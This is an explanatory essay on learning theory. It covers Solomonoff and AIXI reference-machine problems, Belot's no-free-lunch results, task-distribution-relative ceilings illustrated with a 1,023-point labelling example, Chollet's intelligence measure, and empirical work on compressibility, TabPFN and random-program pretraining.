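Program length depends on the programming language, which the theory represents by a universal computer called the reference machine. Changing this machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because a fixed-length compiler can translate programs from one machine to another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) acknowledges that, as a result, a new reference machine changes the bound on the total number of prediction errors by only a constant, but shows that the choice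 of machine can be disastrous for learners that act.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, uses a universal prior over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine whose prior gives a lot of weight to one unusual environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, and gives no reward ever again after any departure from it. The agent could learn that this threat is false only by departing from the policy. As long as the expected future reward from following the policy stays above some minimum, the agent will follow it forever, even if the policy is to do nothing. An agent rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly could be stuck with a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

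A machine like this needn't look strange, since it can run the ordinary machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits each if the minimum reward is a thousandth of the maximum. Those 10 bits would allow a predictor at most about 10 more wrong guesses on a sequence that follows a rule, but they can determine everything an agent ever does. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score has the same weakness because it uses a universal prior to weight environments.

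Requiring short compilers in both directions doesn't solve the problem, because when the policy is simple, the threat is also simple to describe on the ordinary machine. It also still requires an arbitrary choice of machine, now to define what counts as "short". Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how likely universal machines are to imitate one another, but the stable distribution he needed doesn't exist. Deliberate exploration makes an agent's long-run performance independent of the machine, but Leike and Hutter note that the agent then has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

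### No program learns every computable sequence

The universal learner also can't be written as a program. For any program that predicts bits, one can write another that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, producing a computable sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff showed in 2003 that any predictor that satisfies his error bound for every computable source must be uncomputable. He thought the universal learner could still serve as a "Gold Standard", and Hutter likewise recommends approximating it, for example with ordinary data-compression software.

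*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) gives a more general form of the objection. It considers a learner that sees an infinite sequence of bits and predicts each one in advance. The learner learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every sequence it learns therefore consists of a finite beginning followed by the one continuation that the learner would predict perfectly. The finite beginnings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the infinite sequences can't, so every learner learns only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

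This result alone needn't worry someone who thinks the world is computable. There are only countably many computable sequences, and the universal learner learns all of them. But Belot proves more for learners that are programs. He considers only computable sequences and allows a learner to keep making mistakes as long as they become vanishingly rare. He compares successes with failures using a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. One player wants the learner to fail, and can always add enough wrongly predicted bits to push the error rate back up to a half. This player has a computable strategy that always wins, and in that sense failures are far more common than successes.

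Belot also shows that no learner is best. Reversing all of a learner's predictions gives a learner that learns a completely different set of sequences. For any learner, there is another that learns every sequence the first one learns and more.

These results don't depend on any weighting of sequences, which is why Belot calls them absolute. But a set that is rare in his sense can have a probability of 1. With a fair coin, the share of heads settles at a half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which it does are rare by Belot's standard. A learner that fails on nearly all sequences by that standard may therefore almost never fail on the ones it meets. The limit on programs still holds, because no program can meet the universal learner's standard on every computable task, and for any learning program there is a better one.

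### Whether the constants bring the task distribution back

The universal prior is itself a distribution over tasks, and changing the reference machine changes that distribution. Lattimore and Hutter expect compilers between natural machines to be a few hundred bits long. A 500-bit compiler can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, but it adds at most 500 bits to the total log loss.

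An allowance of 500 bits is negligible on a trillion bits of text, but on a thousand coin flips it is half the loss from always predicting 50%. The guarantee that the universal learner does nearly as well as any program also depends on the amount of data. If a modern training recipe fits in 10 kilobytes, the universal learner is at most about 80,000 bits behind it. That gap is trivial for a trillion bits of text, but it makes the guarantee meaningless for a thousand bits, where always predicting 50% loses only 1,000. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly treats Solomonoff's bound as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

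In the puzzle book, the universal learner sees only 2, 4, 8 and weighs a program for doubling against a program for the circle rule. On a machine where the doubling program is 10 bits shorter, it gives doubling 1,024 times the probability, which amounts to assuming a book where p is 99.9%, and on a machine where the circle program is 10 bits shorter, p is 0.1%. Choosing the machine is therefore the same as choosing p, which determines which learner is best. Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary.

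He replies that the sequence should begin with all existing scientific knowledge. The data is then very long, and reasonable machines will mostly make the same predictions. This works well for a learner that has that knowledge. But if the record includes many puzzle books, the learner has learned p from experience, and a different record could give a different answer. The ceiling is then the best performance for a learner with that background, so a person who has read a thousand puzzle books and a newly initialised network would have different ceilings on the same task.

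Settling on one machine permanently still wouldn't give a single figure for all of learning. If each computable sequence has weight 2⁻ᴷ, even the best learner's average total log loss is infinite. This can be shown with the sequences that spell out a whole number n and then continue with zeros. Learning n typically adds about log₂ n bits of loss, and the sequence has weight at least about 1/(n (log₂ n)²), so it contributes at least about 1/(n log₂ n) to the average. The sum of these contributions over all n is infinite. A finite average requires a cap on the length of the data or the complexity of the tasks, and the universal prior includes neither.

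## The view that a ceiling exists only for a stated distribution of tasks

The universal prior gives no finite average until someone caps the length of the data or the complexity of the tasks. On the fourth view, choices like these are part of the definition of a ceiling. A minimum amount of data for learning exists only for a stated task distribution, level of performance and resource.

If D is the task distribution and the resource is examples, the ceiling is set at the smallest number n for which some learner, given n examples of whichever task comes up, reaches the target performance on average over D. If the resource is computation, n counts arithmetic steps instead. The minimum is taken over all possible learners, including any whose designers knew D exactly. No learner knows in advance which task it will get.

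### A row of 1,023 points

Suppose each task is to label 1,023 points in a row with 0 or 1. The points might be doses of a drug in increasing order, with a 1 for each dose that works. In one kind of task, the labels switch from 0 to 1 at one of the points or not at all, so there are 1,024 possible rules. A learner that can choose which points to ask about should begin with the middle one, because either answer leaves 512 rules. Each further label halves the number again, so ten labels always identify the rule. Nine labels are not always enough, because they have only 512 possible outcomes.

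In another kind of task, exactly one point has the label 1. There are 1,023 possible rules, almost as many as before, but a label of 0 eliminates only one of them, so the learner may have to ask about 1,022 points. In a third kind, every possible labelling is equally likely, as in the averaging theorem, and the learner needs all 1,023 labels.

The table gives the fewest labels needed for each target if all rules of a given kind are equally likely.

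| Target | One switch | A single 1 | Any labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of points right, on average | 2 | 0 | 819 |
| 99% of points right, on average | 5 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Every point certain to be right | 10 | 1,022 | 1,023 |

After two labels, 256 of the switch rules remain. A learner that picks the middle one mislabels 64 points on average, or about 6%. In tasks with a single 1, a learner that answers 0 everywhere gets 99.9% of the points right without seeing any labels, so these tasks are the easiest of the three kinds for the first two targets. For the last target, they are almost as hard as patternless tasks.

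The number of labels needed also depends on whether the learner chooses its points. When there is one switch, a learner that chooses its points needs 5 labels to get 99% of the points right, and one given random points needs about 47. A 90% chance of naming the exact switch point takes 10 labels with chosen points and 921 with random ones. Any n labelled points divide the 1,024 rules into n + 1 groups, and the labels identify the right group but not the right rule within it. After n random labels, the learner's chance of naming the right rule is therefore (n + 1)/1,024.

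Which learner is more efficient can depend on whether we count examples or computation. Suppose the labels come from a cipher with a secret 100-bit key. After 120 labels, the chance that any wrong key still fits is only about one in a million. But with a good cipher, nobody knows a much better way to find the key than trying all of the roughly 10³⁰ possibilities. A learner that asks for all 1,023 labels doesn't have to search. Searching for the key takes about an eighth as many examples, but no computer could finish the search.

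### The cost of covering two kinds of task

Now suppose half the tasks in D have one switch, half are arbitrary labellings, and the learner doesn't know which kind it has. The ten labels from the binary search can't tell it. Each of the 1,024 possible sets of ten labels fits exactly one switch rule, and an arbitrary labelling is equally likely to produce any of them, so the odds between the two kinds of task stay even.

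The learner can then use the one switch rule that fits to predict the labels of ten more points. If the task has a switch, all ten predictions are correct, whereas an arbitrary labelling matches all ten with probability 1/1,024. Ten correct predictions make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of a switch, and the learner can stop. If any prediction fails, the labelling is arbitrary and the learner requests the remaining labels.

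On tasks with a switch, this learner uses 20 labels and a specialist uses 10. But it nearly always gets arbitrary labellings completely right, while the specialist gets about half of the unseen points wrong. The difference on switch tasks stays at ten labels however many points there are, so with about a million points the specialist would need 20 labels and this learner 30. Similarly, the mixture bound adds a fixed number of bits however long the data is.

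Covering both kinds takes few extra labels because they are so different. If the learner instead had to tell a clean switch from a switch with one exception, ten extra labels would find the exception only about 1% of the time, and it would have to check nearly every point to rule the exception out. This matters only if the learner must get every point right, since ignoring one exception gets 0.1% of the points wrong.

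### Learners that take a model as input

Binary search works here because its designer assumed there was only one switch. The user can supply the assumption instead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish data-only algorithms, which draw conclusions from data alone, from model-dependent ones, which also take a model as input. The model is a set of candidate rules or a weighting of them, and it supplies the inductive bias. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorems are about data-only algorithms, whereas many standard methods are model-dependent.

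In the puzzle-book example, C and D are data-only learners, and neither is best for every book. A model-dependent learner takes the three terms and the share p of doublings. It predicts doubling if p is above ½ and the circle rule otherwise. This policy is the best possible for every book if the supplied p is correct.

One of their main examples is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a set of candidate rules the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If there are N candidates and n examples drawn independently from the same source, its expected error is at most √(ln N / 2n) above that of the best candidate, whatever the source. With 1,000 examples, this limit is 5.9 percentage points for 1,024 candidates and only 8.3 for a million, so a user who is unsure what to assume can include many possibilities with little increase in the limit.

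The method that picks the candidate rule with the fewest mistakes does nearly as well as the best rule in whatever set the user supplies. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, approaches the worst rule at the same rate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the theorems leave the two methods equally justified. They call the first method's guarantee a model-relative justification.

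A Bayesian learner can use the task distribution D as its initial weighting of tasks and update the weights as examples arrive. If D is correct, no other learner that sees the same examples does better on average, so this learner's average performance is the ceiling for D. The same procedure is therefore best for every task distribution if computation is unlimited and someone supplies D, but no procedure is best for all of them without that input.

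Someone still has to justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inference from experience relies on some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all rely on the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A person predicting tides and a person sorting mushrooms can defend their assumptions separately. Each defence will rest on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this local view doesn't answer Hume. They also say that separating the method from the model is much harder in deep learning. This makes it hard to tell how close today's AI models are to a ceiling, because nobody has written down the assumptions built into them.

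### Weighting every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) tries to set a single D for all purposes. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The definition covers every computable environment, including those that involve chance.

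An agent's score is its expected total reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and summed over all environments. The weights come from the universal prior, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

This cap on rewards means an agent has to learn quickly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in round k if it acts differently than it did in the previous round. An agent that misses the first ten rewards has lost 99.9% of the total. The amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure is therefore relevant to sample efficiency but gives no ceiling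 on compute efficiency.

An agent can have the highest score without being best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time. The player keeps a note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will say "yes", but the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. The sensible player still scores higher overall, because a game with this trap needs a longer description than the same game without it, and so has less weight in the score.

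By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a very simple agent that tallies which actions have earned rewards after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, and suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind, since much of the brain specialises in processing signals from the human senses.

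They admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter's later result about badly chosen machines makes that hard to rely on. Turning the definition into a test also isn't straightforward, because a program can approach the true score but never calculate it exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

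*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify how those environments are weighted. Legg and Hutter defend the razor partly on the grounds that intelligence tests reward it. After 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, the expected answer is 10, although other rules fit. This is good evidence of what test writers value, but much weaker evidence that simple environments deserve most of the weight in a measure meant to apply to every possible agent. Legg and Hutter's other argument relies on the universal prior's guarantees, which don't depend on human tests but leave the choice of reference machine open.

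### Limiting the scope to human tasks

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that any measure of intelligence has to begin with a stated scope of tasks, and he rejects a single absolute scale. He says the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope people can meaningfully assess at present. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. He expects good runners to do well at swimming and sit-ups too, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness, but even a very fit person isn't adapted to the surface of Venus.

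His formula scores a learner on each task and averages the scores over the scope. The score is the value of the task, times the skill required, times the difficulty of generalising, divided by the sum of the learner's prior knowledge and its experience. He also averages over the possible courses of training, counting any that don't reach the required skill as zero. He measures difficulty, priors and experience by program length, as shares of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

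Suppose that program is 100 bits long, and the value and the required skill are both 1. The learner starts with 10 of the bits, so its priors are 0.1. The training examples contain the other 90, but the shortest program that gets the examples right uses only 30 of these and leaves out 60 needed for new cases, so the difficulty is 0.6. A learner that absorbs everything relevant the first time has an experience of 0.9 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. A learner that has to see everything twice has an experience of 1.8 and scores about 0.32. If a learner must end up with all 100 bits, they have to come from its priors or its experience, so no learner with the same priors can reliably score more than 0.6 on this task.

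Chollet thinks it is generally impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only learners with similar priors. He takes his list of priors from a theory in developmental psychology that people are born knowing the basics of number and geometry, that objects persist and move as wholes, and that some things have goals. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find each puzzle's rule from about three worked examples and apply it to a new grid. Neither the test-taker nor its developers should know the evaluation puzzles beforehand, and 200 of them are private.

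The formula measures only how efficiently a learner uses information. Chollet says the definition could also include efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that how efficiently someone acquires skills covers everything people mean by intelligence. That is a fair criticism of a definition of intelligence, but it matters less for a ceiling on learning, which concerns only efficiency.

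### When a table of answers is the best learner

If D is a single known task, the best learner is a lookup table of the answers, which needs no examples. Even if D contains 1,000 known tasks, the learner can store a table for each, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no examples may be enough to show which one to use.

Legg and Hutter discuss the same objection to the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging messages. A machine with a big enough table of answers could pass without any intelligence. The table would be impossibly large in practice, but the objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour. They mention a proposed remedy, requiring that the machine also have a compressed representation of its subject, which a table is not.

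Chollet describes a program that keeps a growing table of every situation it meets, each with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar one in the table. The program hardly generalises, but it can master any task that supplies unlimited training data, such as a video game. Chollet thinks the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at a restricted version of the game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

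One remedy is to make D so broad that a table can't replace learning. In the row of 1,023 points, a learner that stores all 1,024 switch rules still needs ten labels to find out which one applies. In general, if the tasks are equally likely and the labels are yes or no, a learner needs at least as many labels as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks to identify the task with certainty. This minimum applies even to the best possible learner, however much it has prepared. But the tasks with a single 1 show that the best possible learner can need a hundred times as many labels as this minimum.

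The other remedy is to count the length of a learner's prior knowledge as well as the number of examples it needs. The assumption that the labels switch once takes a line or two of code, while a full table of the 1,024 rules has about a million entries. A learner using either one needs ten labels, so a ceiling based only on examples doesn't distinguish between them.

Chollet's formula gives equal weight to a bit of built-in knowledge and a bit of experience, but other weightings are possible, and the right one depends on the purpose. Someone estimating the cost of building a capable AI system from scratch should count all of its training. An employer who wants to know how quickly an existing model could learn a new job can leave out its earlier training, just as they would leave out a new employee's years at school. For the same model and tasks, the least data needed could be trillions of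 words by the first count and a handful of examples by the second.

### Who chooses the tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether they cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. Each scope would lead to a different task distribution D, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Legg and Hutter come closest to a neutral choice, since computation doesn't belong to any culture or species, but they still have to pick a reference machine. Chollet says the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

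A ceiling that depends on a task distribution is still objective. Anyone who accepts the definition will agree that identifying a switch among 1,023 points takes ten labels, whether or not they care about such tasks. But two people who make different claims about "the ceiling" may not be contradicting each other if they assume different task distributions.

The phrase "tasks humans face" doesn't define a task distribution, because it leaves out how much each task counts. Suppose nine tasks in ten have one switch, the tenth is an arbitrary labelling, and the learner knows which kind it has. To be certain of every label, it needs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,023 labels on average, or about 111. If only one task in a hundred is arbitrary, the average is 20. A learner at the ceiling would seem more than five times as efficient after this shift, even though it hadn't changed. In the first mix, the arbitrary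 tasks account for 102 of the 111 labels, so the average depends mainly on how many unusual and difficult tasks are included, which is probably what people would find hardest to agree on.

The tasks also change. Nobody debugged software two centuries ago, and tasks drop off the list when machines take them over. Setting a date would solve this, for example by counting only the work people were paid to do in 2026. But a lookup table does best on a fixed, published list of tasks.

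A better solution is to publish the rule that generates the tasks but keep the tasks themselves secret. In the row of points, everyone can know that the switch is equally likely to be anywhere without knowing where it is. Nobody has such a rule for human tasks. Chollet deliberately chose puzzles that are hard to generate automatically, because a public generator would let developers practise on unlimited examples. That makes ARC harder to game, but it also means that ARC's tasks don't come from a stated distribution. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for human tasks the way one can calculate the ten labels. Researchers can only estimate it from samples like ARC, and an estimate from one sample applies to other human tasks only to the extent that the tasks share a structure.

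## Whether real-world tasks share enough structure for one learner

Almost every possible labelling of a dataset is patternless, so no program much shorter than the full list of labels can reproduce it. If short programs can reproduce the labels in real datasets, then real tasks are unlike the ones that dominate the no-free-lunch average. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested this with neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* and concluded that real tasks share enough structure for a single learner to handle a wide range of them.

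### Compressing the labels of real datasets

A trained classifier assigns a probability to every possible label. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses those probabilities to write the true labels in a code about as long as the classifier's total log loss in bits. Anyone with the inputs, the classifier and the code can recover every label. The Kolmogorov complexity of the labels, given the inputs, is therefore at most the combined length of the code and the classifier, plus a small overhead.

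Suppose a file contains a million yes-or-no labels, and a 100,000-bit classifier is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Encoding the labels using its predictions takes about 469,000 bits. With the classifier included, the total is about 569,000 bits, compared with 1,000,000 for a plain list of the labels.

This method nearly always fails on random labels, and Goldblum and colleagues use that failure to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose each of n labels is equally likely to be any of C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has an average loss of at least log₂ C − [K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c]/n bits per label, where K is the classifier's length in bits and c is a small constant. On a million random yes-or-no labels, a 100,000-bit classifier has almost no chance of an average loss below about 0.9 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Even that small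 reduction would come from storing labels in the classifier.

Wolpert's theorem concerns performance on unseen cases, averaged over all labellings. This theorem applies to almost every random dataset individually, and it includes the cases the classifier trained on. It does not limit a classifier whose description is as long as the dataset, because such a classifier can memorise the whole dataset.

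Goldblum and colleagues then compressed real labels. They took tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets, and discarded examples until every class was equally common, so that a network couldn't save bits by naming the most common class. To keep each network's description short, they let training adjust the weights in only 250 to 2,000 randomly chosen directions and rounded the result. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain list. The same was true when small image networks compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, even counting about 2.5 kilobytes for the decoding program.

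The inputs are compressible too. An ordinary compression program shrank a large file of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled its contents. If every possible file of the original size were equally likely, the chance of getting one this compressible would be less than 1 in 10 to the power 1.29 billion.

So real labels are far from random, but compression can't show how far. A compressed file gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can compute the true value. The labels in the example above need at most 569,000 bits, but a 500-bit rule might generate all of them. In Lattimore and Hutter's error bound for the simplest-rule classifier, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the complexity of the true labelling, so the difference between 500 and 569,000 bits changes that number by a factor of more than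 a thousand. Estimating the distance to a ceiling would require knowing that factor.

Compressibility is also weak evidence about which learner is best. Any classifier, whether a neural network or a short list of rules, compresses a dataset's labels if it does clearly better than chance and the dataset is large enough.

### Image networks applied to tables

A convolutional network is a neural network for images that looks for small patterns, such as edges, anywhere in a picture. Tables lack such patterns because their columns, such as a passenger's age, have no natural neighbours. Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless turned each row of a table into an image with one pixel per column, plus blank pixels where necessary, and trained a small convolutional network on tasks such as predicting flight delays and clicks on advertisements.

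The networks did well on the tables, and the researchers could prove an upper limit on their error. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a classifier's error on new cases is at most its training error plus √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n], where K is its length in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a 10,000-bit classifier and 99% confidence, the added term is 18.6 percentage points with 100,000 examples and 5.9 with a million. The guaranteed limits for the networks were close to their measured errors. The researchers conclude that a preference for simple rules accounts for almost all of the networks' success, since the part of their design meant for images was useless on tables.

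This is good evidence that an inductive bias designed for one field need not make a learner fail in another. It is weaker evidence that one learner is enough, because the guarantee does not show how much better a learner designed for tables would have done. A convolutional network would be an unusual choice for tabular data, and the results with tables described below show that the choice of method matters.

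### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a simplicity bias in language models. They wrote a small language whose formulas generate number sequences by combining the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i starts from 0. They listed every formula with up to seven operations, then measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3 gave to each resulting sequence, using 30 digits each time to keep the comparison fair.

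The probability the model gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's shortest formula grew longer, much as it does under the universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the small versions did. Simplicity still depends on the language the formulas are written in. In this language, the circle rule from the puzzle book takes three operations (i × i + i + 2), but no formula can produce a sequence that doubles forever, because none can grow that fast.

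GPT-3 had already been trained on a huge amount of human text, so the researchers repeated the exercise with untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. They generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits from each model and measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Strings of fair coin flips averaged 98.36, and strings from three sizes of untrained network averaged about 98.00. After training, the averages ranged from 60.81 for the smallest network to 46.34 for the largest.

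Goldblum and colleagues treat the untrained result as a sign that the preference is built into the design. There are too many samples for the difference from coin flips to be an accident, but it is only about a third of a bit in a hundred. By this measure, nearly all of the preference comes from training. This matters for any limit on learning efficiency, because a model needs data to pick up a bias from human text but not to have one that comes with its design.

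In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that many kinds of model can memorise random labels and still generalise when trained on real ones, provided they can represent almost any rule but mildly prefer simple ones. Many researchers have regarded this ability as a puzzle peculiar to neural networks. Wilson calls the preference for simple rules a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on which rules a learner can represent. If he is right, neural networks work partly because of a general principle that many learners could share.

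### Choosing a learner automatically

Goldblum and colleagues argue that cross-validation can pick a suitable learner for each problem using little extra data. They are answering a common argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorems, that an expert has to examine each problem and make that choice. If a program chooses among 100 million models by testing each on the same 20,000 held-out examples, they calculate that the chosen model's error on new cases will, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. Their own formula gives a tighter bound of 2.4 points.

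They go further and consider every model that a very short program can describe. A near state-of-the-art image network fits into 280 characters of code, so they expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough to choose among all programs of that length. But 280 characters are 2,240 bits at eight bits a character, and with 50,000 examples the formula guarantees only that the gap is at most 12.5 points. Reducing that limit to 3.4 points would take about 670,000 examples.

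However, if each of the 100 million models took one hour to train, the selection would take about 11,400 years of machine time. Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical and use it only to show that overfitting isn't the obstacle. The result therefore concerns sample efficiency. It holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption Wolpert refuses to make.

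A version that needs less computation combines two networks. GoogLeNet is a small image network that does well on small datasets, while ViT-B/16 is a large one that does well on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. The combined learner takes a weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the large one.

| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
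| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on two of the datasets and is three points behind it on CIFAR-100. A combination with a different large network, Swin-B, avoids that loss but is slightly behind Swin-B on ImageNet. Covering both situations loses little accuracy, as it did for the learner that had to tell one-switch tasks from arbitrary ones, but it takes more computation because both networks have to be trained and run.

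### Tables as a test case

Tables are a hard test for a general learner because a column can mean something different in every dataset. Gradient-boosted trees were the best method for about twenty years. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published a paper titled *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* One reason is that ordinary neural networks do worse when the answer changes abruptly, as it does at a rule's cut-off.

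Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented TabPFN, a neural network that reversed this result on small tables. They trained it only on artificial tables, about 100 million of them, generated by a program they wrote. For each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and feeds random noise into it. At each link, it transforms the numbers with a small random neural network, a decision tree or a rounding step, then adds more noise. It picks some points in the diagram as columns and one as the answer to predict.

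TabPFN was trained on invented tables. The network received each table whole, with some answers hidden, and had to fill them in. It fills in the missing answers in a real table the same way, in a single pass and without adjusting its weights. Hollmann and colleagues describe this as approximate Bayesian prediction, with the program that generated the tables as the prior over tasks. If the approximation were perfect, no learner could do better on average on tasks drawn from that program. TabPFN's performance on real tables would then show how closely the invented tasks resemble real ones.

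TabPFN was compared with other methods on 57 real datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Scores on each dataset were rescaled so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.952 after tuning, and CatBoost, the best of the tree methods, averaged 0.822. CatBoost still won on some individual datasets. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN outperformed a combination of the strongest other methods that had been tuned for four hours.

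Those 2.8 seconds do not include pre-training, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors. In two weeks, a researcher could tune tree models for four hours on each of 84 datasets, using cheaper hardware. The general learner is therefore worth pre-training for someone with thousands of tables but not for someone with one, as expected when much of what must be learned is common to the tasks.

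The first TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows, and the 2025 version up to 10,000. Prior Labs, which develops the software, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, the latest version outperforms tree-based models tuned for eight hours. It was still trained only on invented tables. The company also reports a clear improvement over the previous version across a standard set of benchmarks, so the earlier network can't have reached the best possible performance on real tables.

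Evidence from outside the company is mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose when they do. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores across 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, another tree method. TabPFN kept its lead under eight kinds of deliberate damage to the data, although for one kind the lead could not be distinguished from zero.

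Tabular foundation models do less well on medical records. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two databases of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 scored higher on the standard diabetes and heart disease datasets, but by less than the scores vary between runs. The title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also suggests that the advantage over older methods disappears in some hospital data.

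Intensive-care databases usually cover far more patients than the standard diabetes and heart-disease datasets. An inductive bias helps most when examples are scarce, so a general learner's lead should shrink as the data grows. This would explain a tie with tree-based models, but not a loss to them. Perhaps the records contain patterns that are rare in the synthetic tables, or the network uses very large tables less well than trees do.

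### Training on random programs

TabPFN's invented training tasks were designed to resemble real tables. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tried to do without knowledge of what real data look like. Like the universal prior, his method generates data by running computations on random input. The computation adds no information, but it does add structure, some of which might also occur in real data.

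Bloem passed strings of random or constant characters through an LSTM with random weights. He returned the output to the pool of strings, to go through another random LSTM later, so that patterns built up in layers. He then trained a transformer to predict about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long. Without further training, he tested it on text and code that included Wikipedia, a German book and the Linux source code.

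Guessing at random among 256 characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and the transformer did better than that on every test. A stricter comparison is a Markov model, which predicts each character from how often it has followed the previous few characters in the same passage. On the real text and code, the transformer clearly did better than the best Markov model, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. The transformer did worse than the best Markov model on most of the artificial tests. It never mastered one that repeats a simple pattern, six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, although a perfect predictor would have a loss of only half a bit per character.

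Bloem replies to the no-free-lunch theorem that his method assumes only that some computational process generated the data. The mixture bound then applies to any class of programs that includes this process. He proves that repeated passes through random networks approach the full universal prior, but each pass increases the number of bits by which the learner may fall behind. He concedes that "universal" is a slight overstatement, since his sequences are short and his networks small.

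Pre-training on random programs improves sample efficiency on real data but worsens compute efficiency, at least on the first few tasks. When Bloem continued training on Wikipedia text or Linux code, the pre-trained network reached its final performance about a million examples sooner than a network trained from scratch, and both ended up at a similar level. Pre-training took 20 million artificial examples, so it is worthwhile only if the network is reused for many tasks or real examples are very scarce.

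### One factor behind benchmark scores

Another way to look for shared structure is to compare how models rank on different benchmarks. If the benchmark tasks were random labellings, the rankings would be uncorrelated. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

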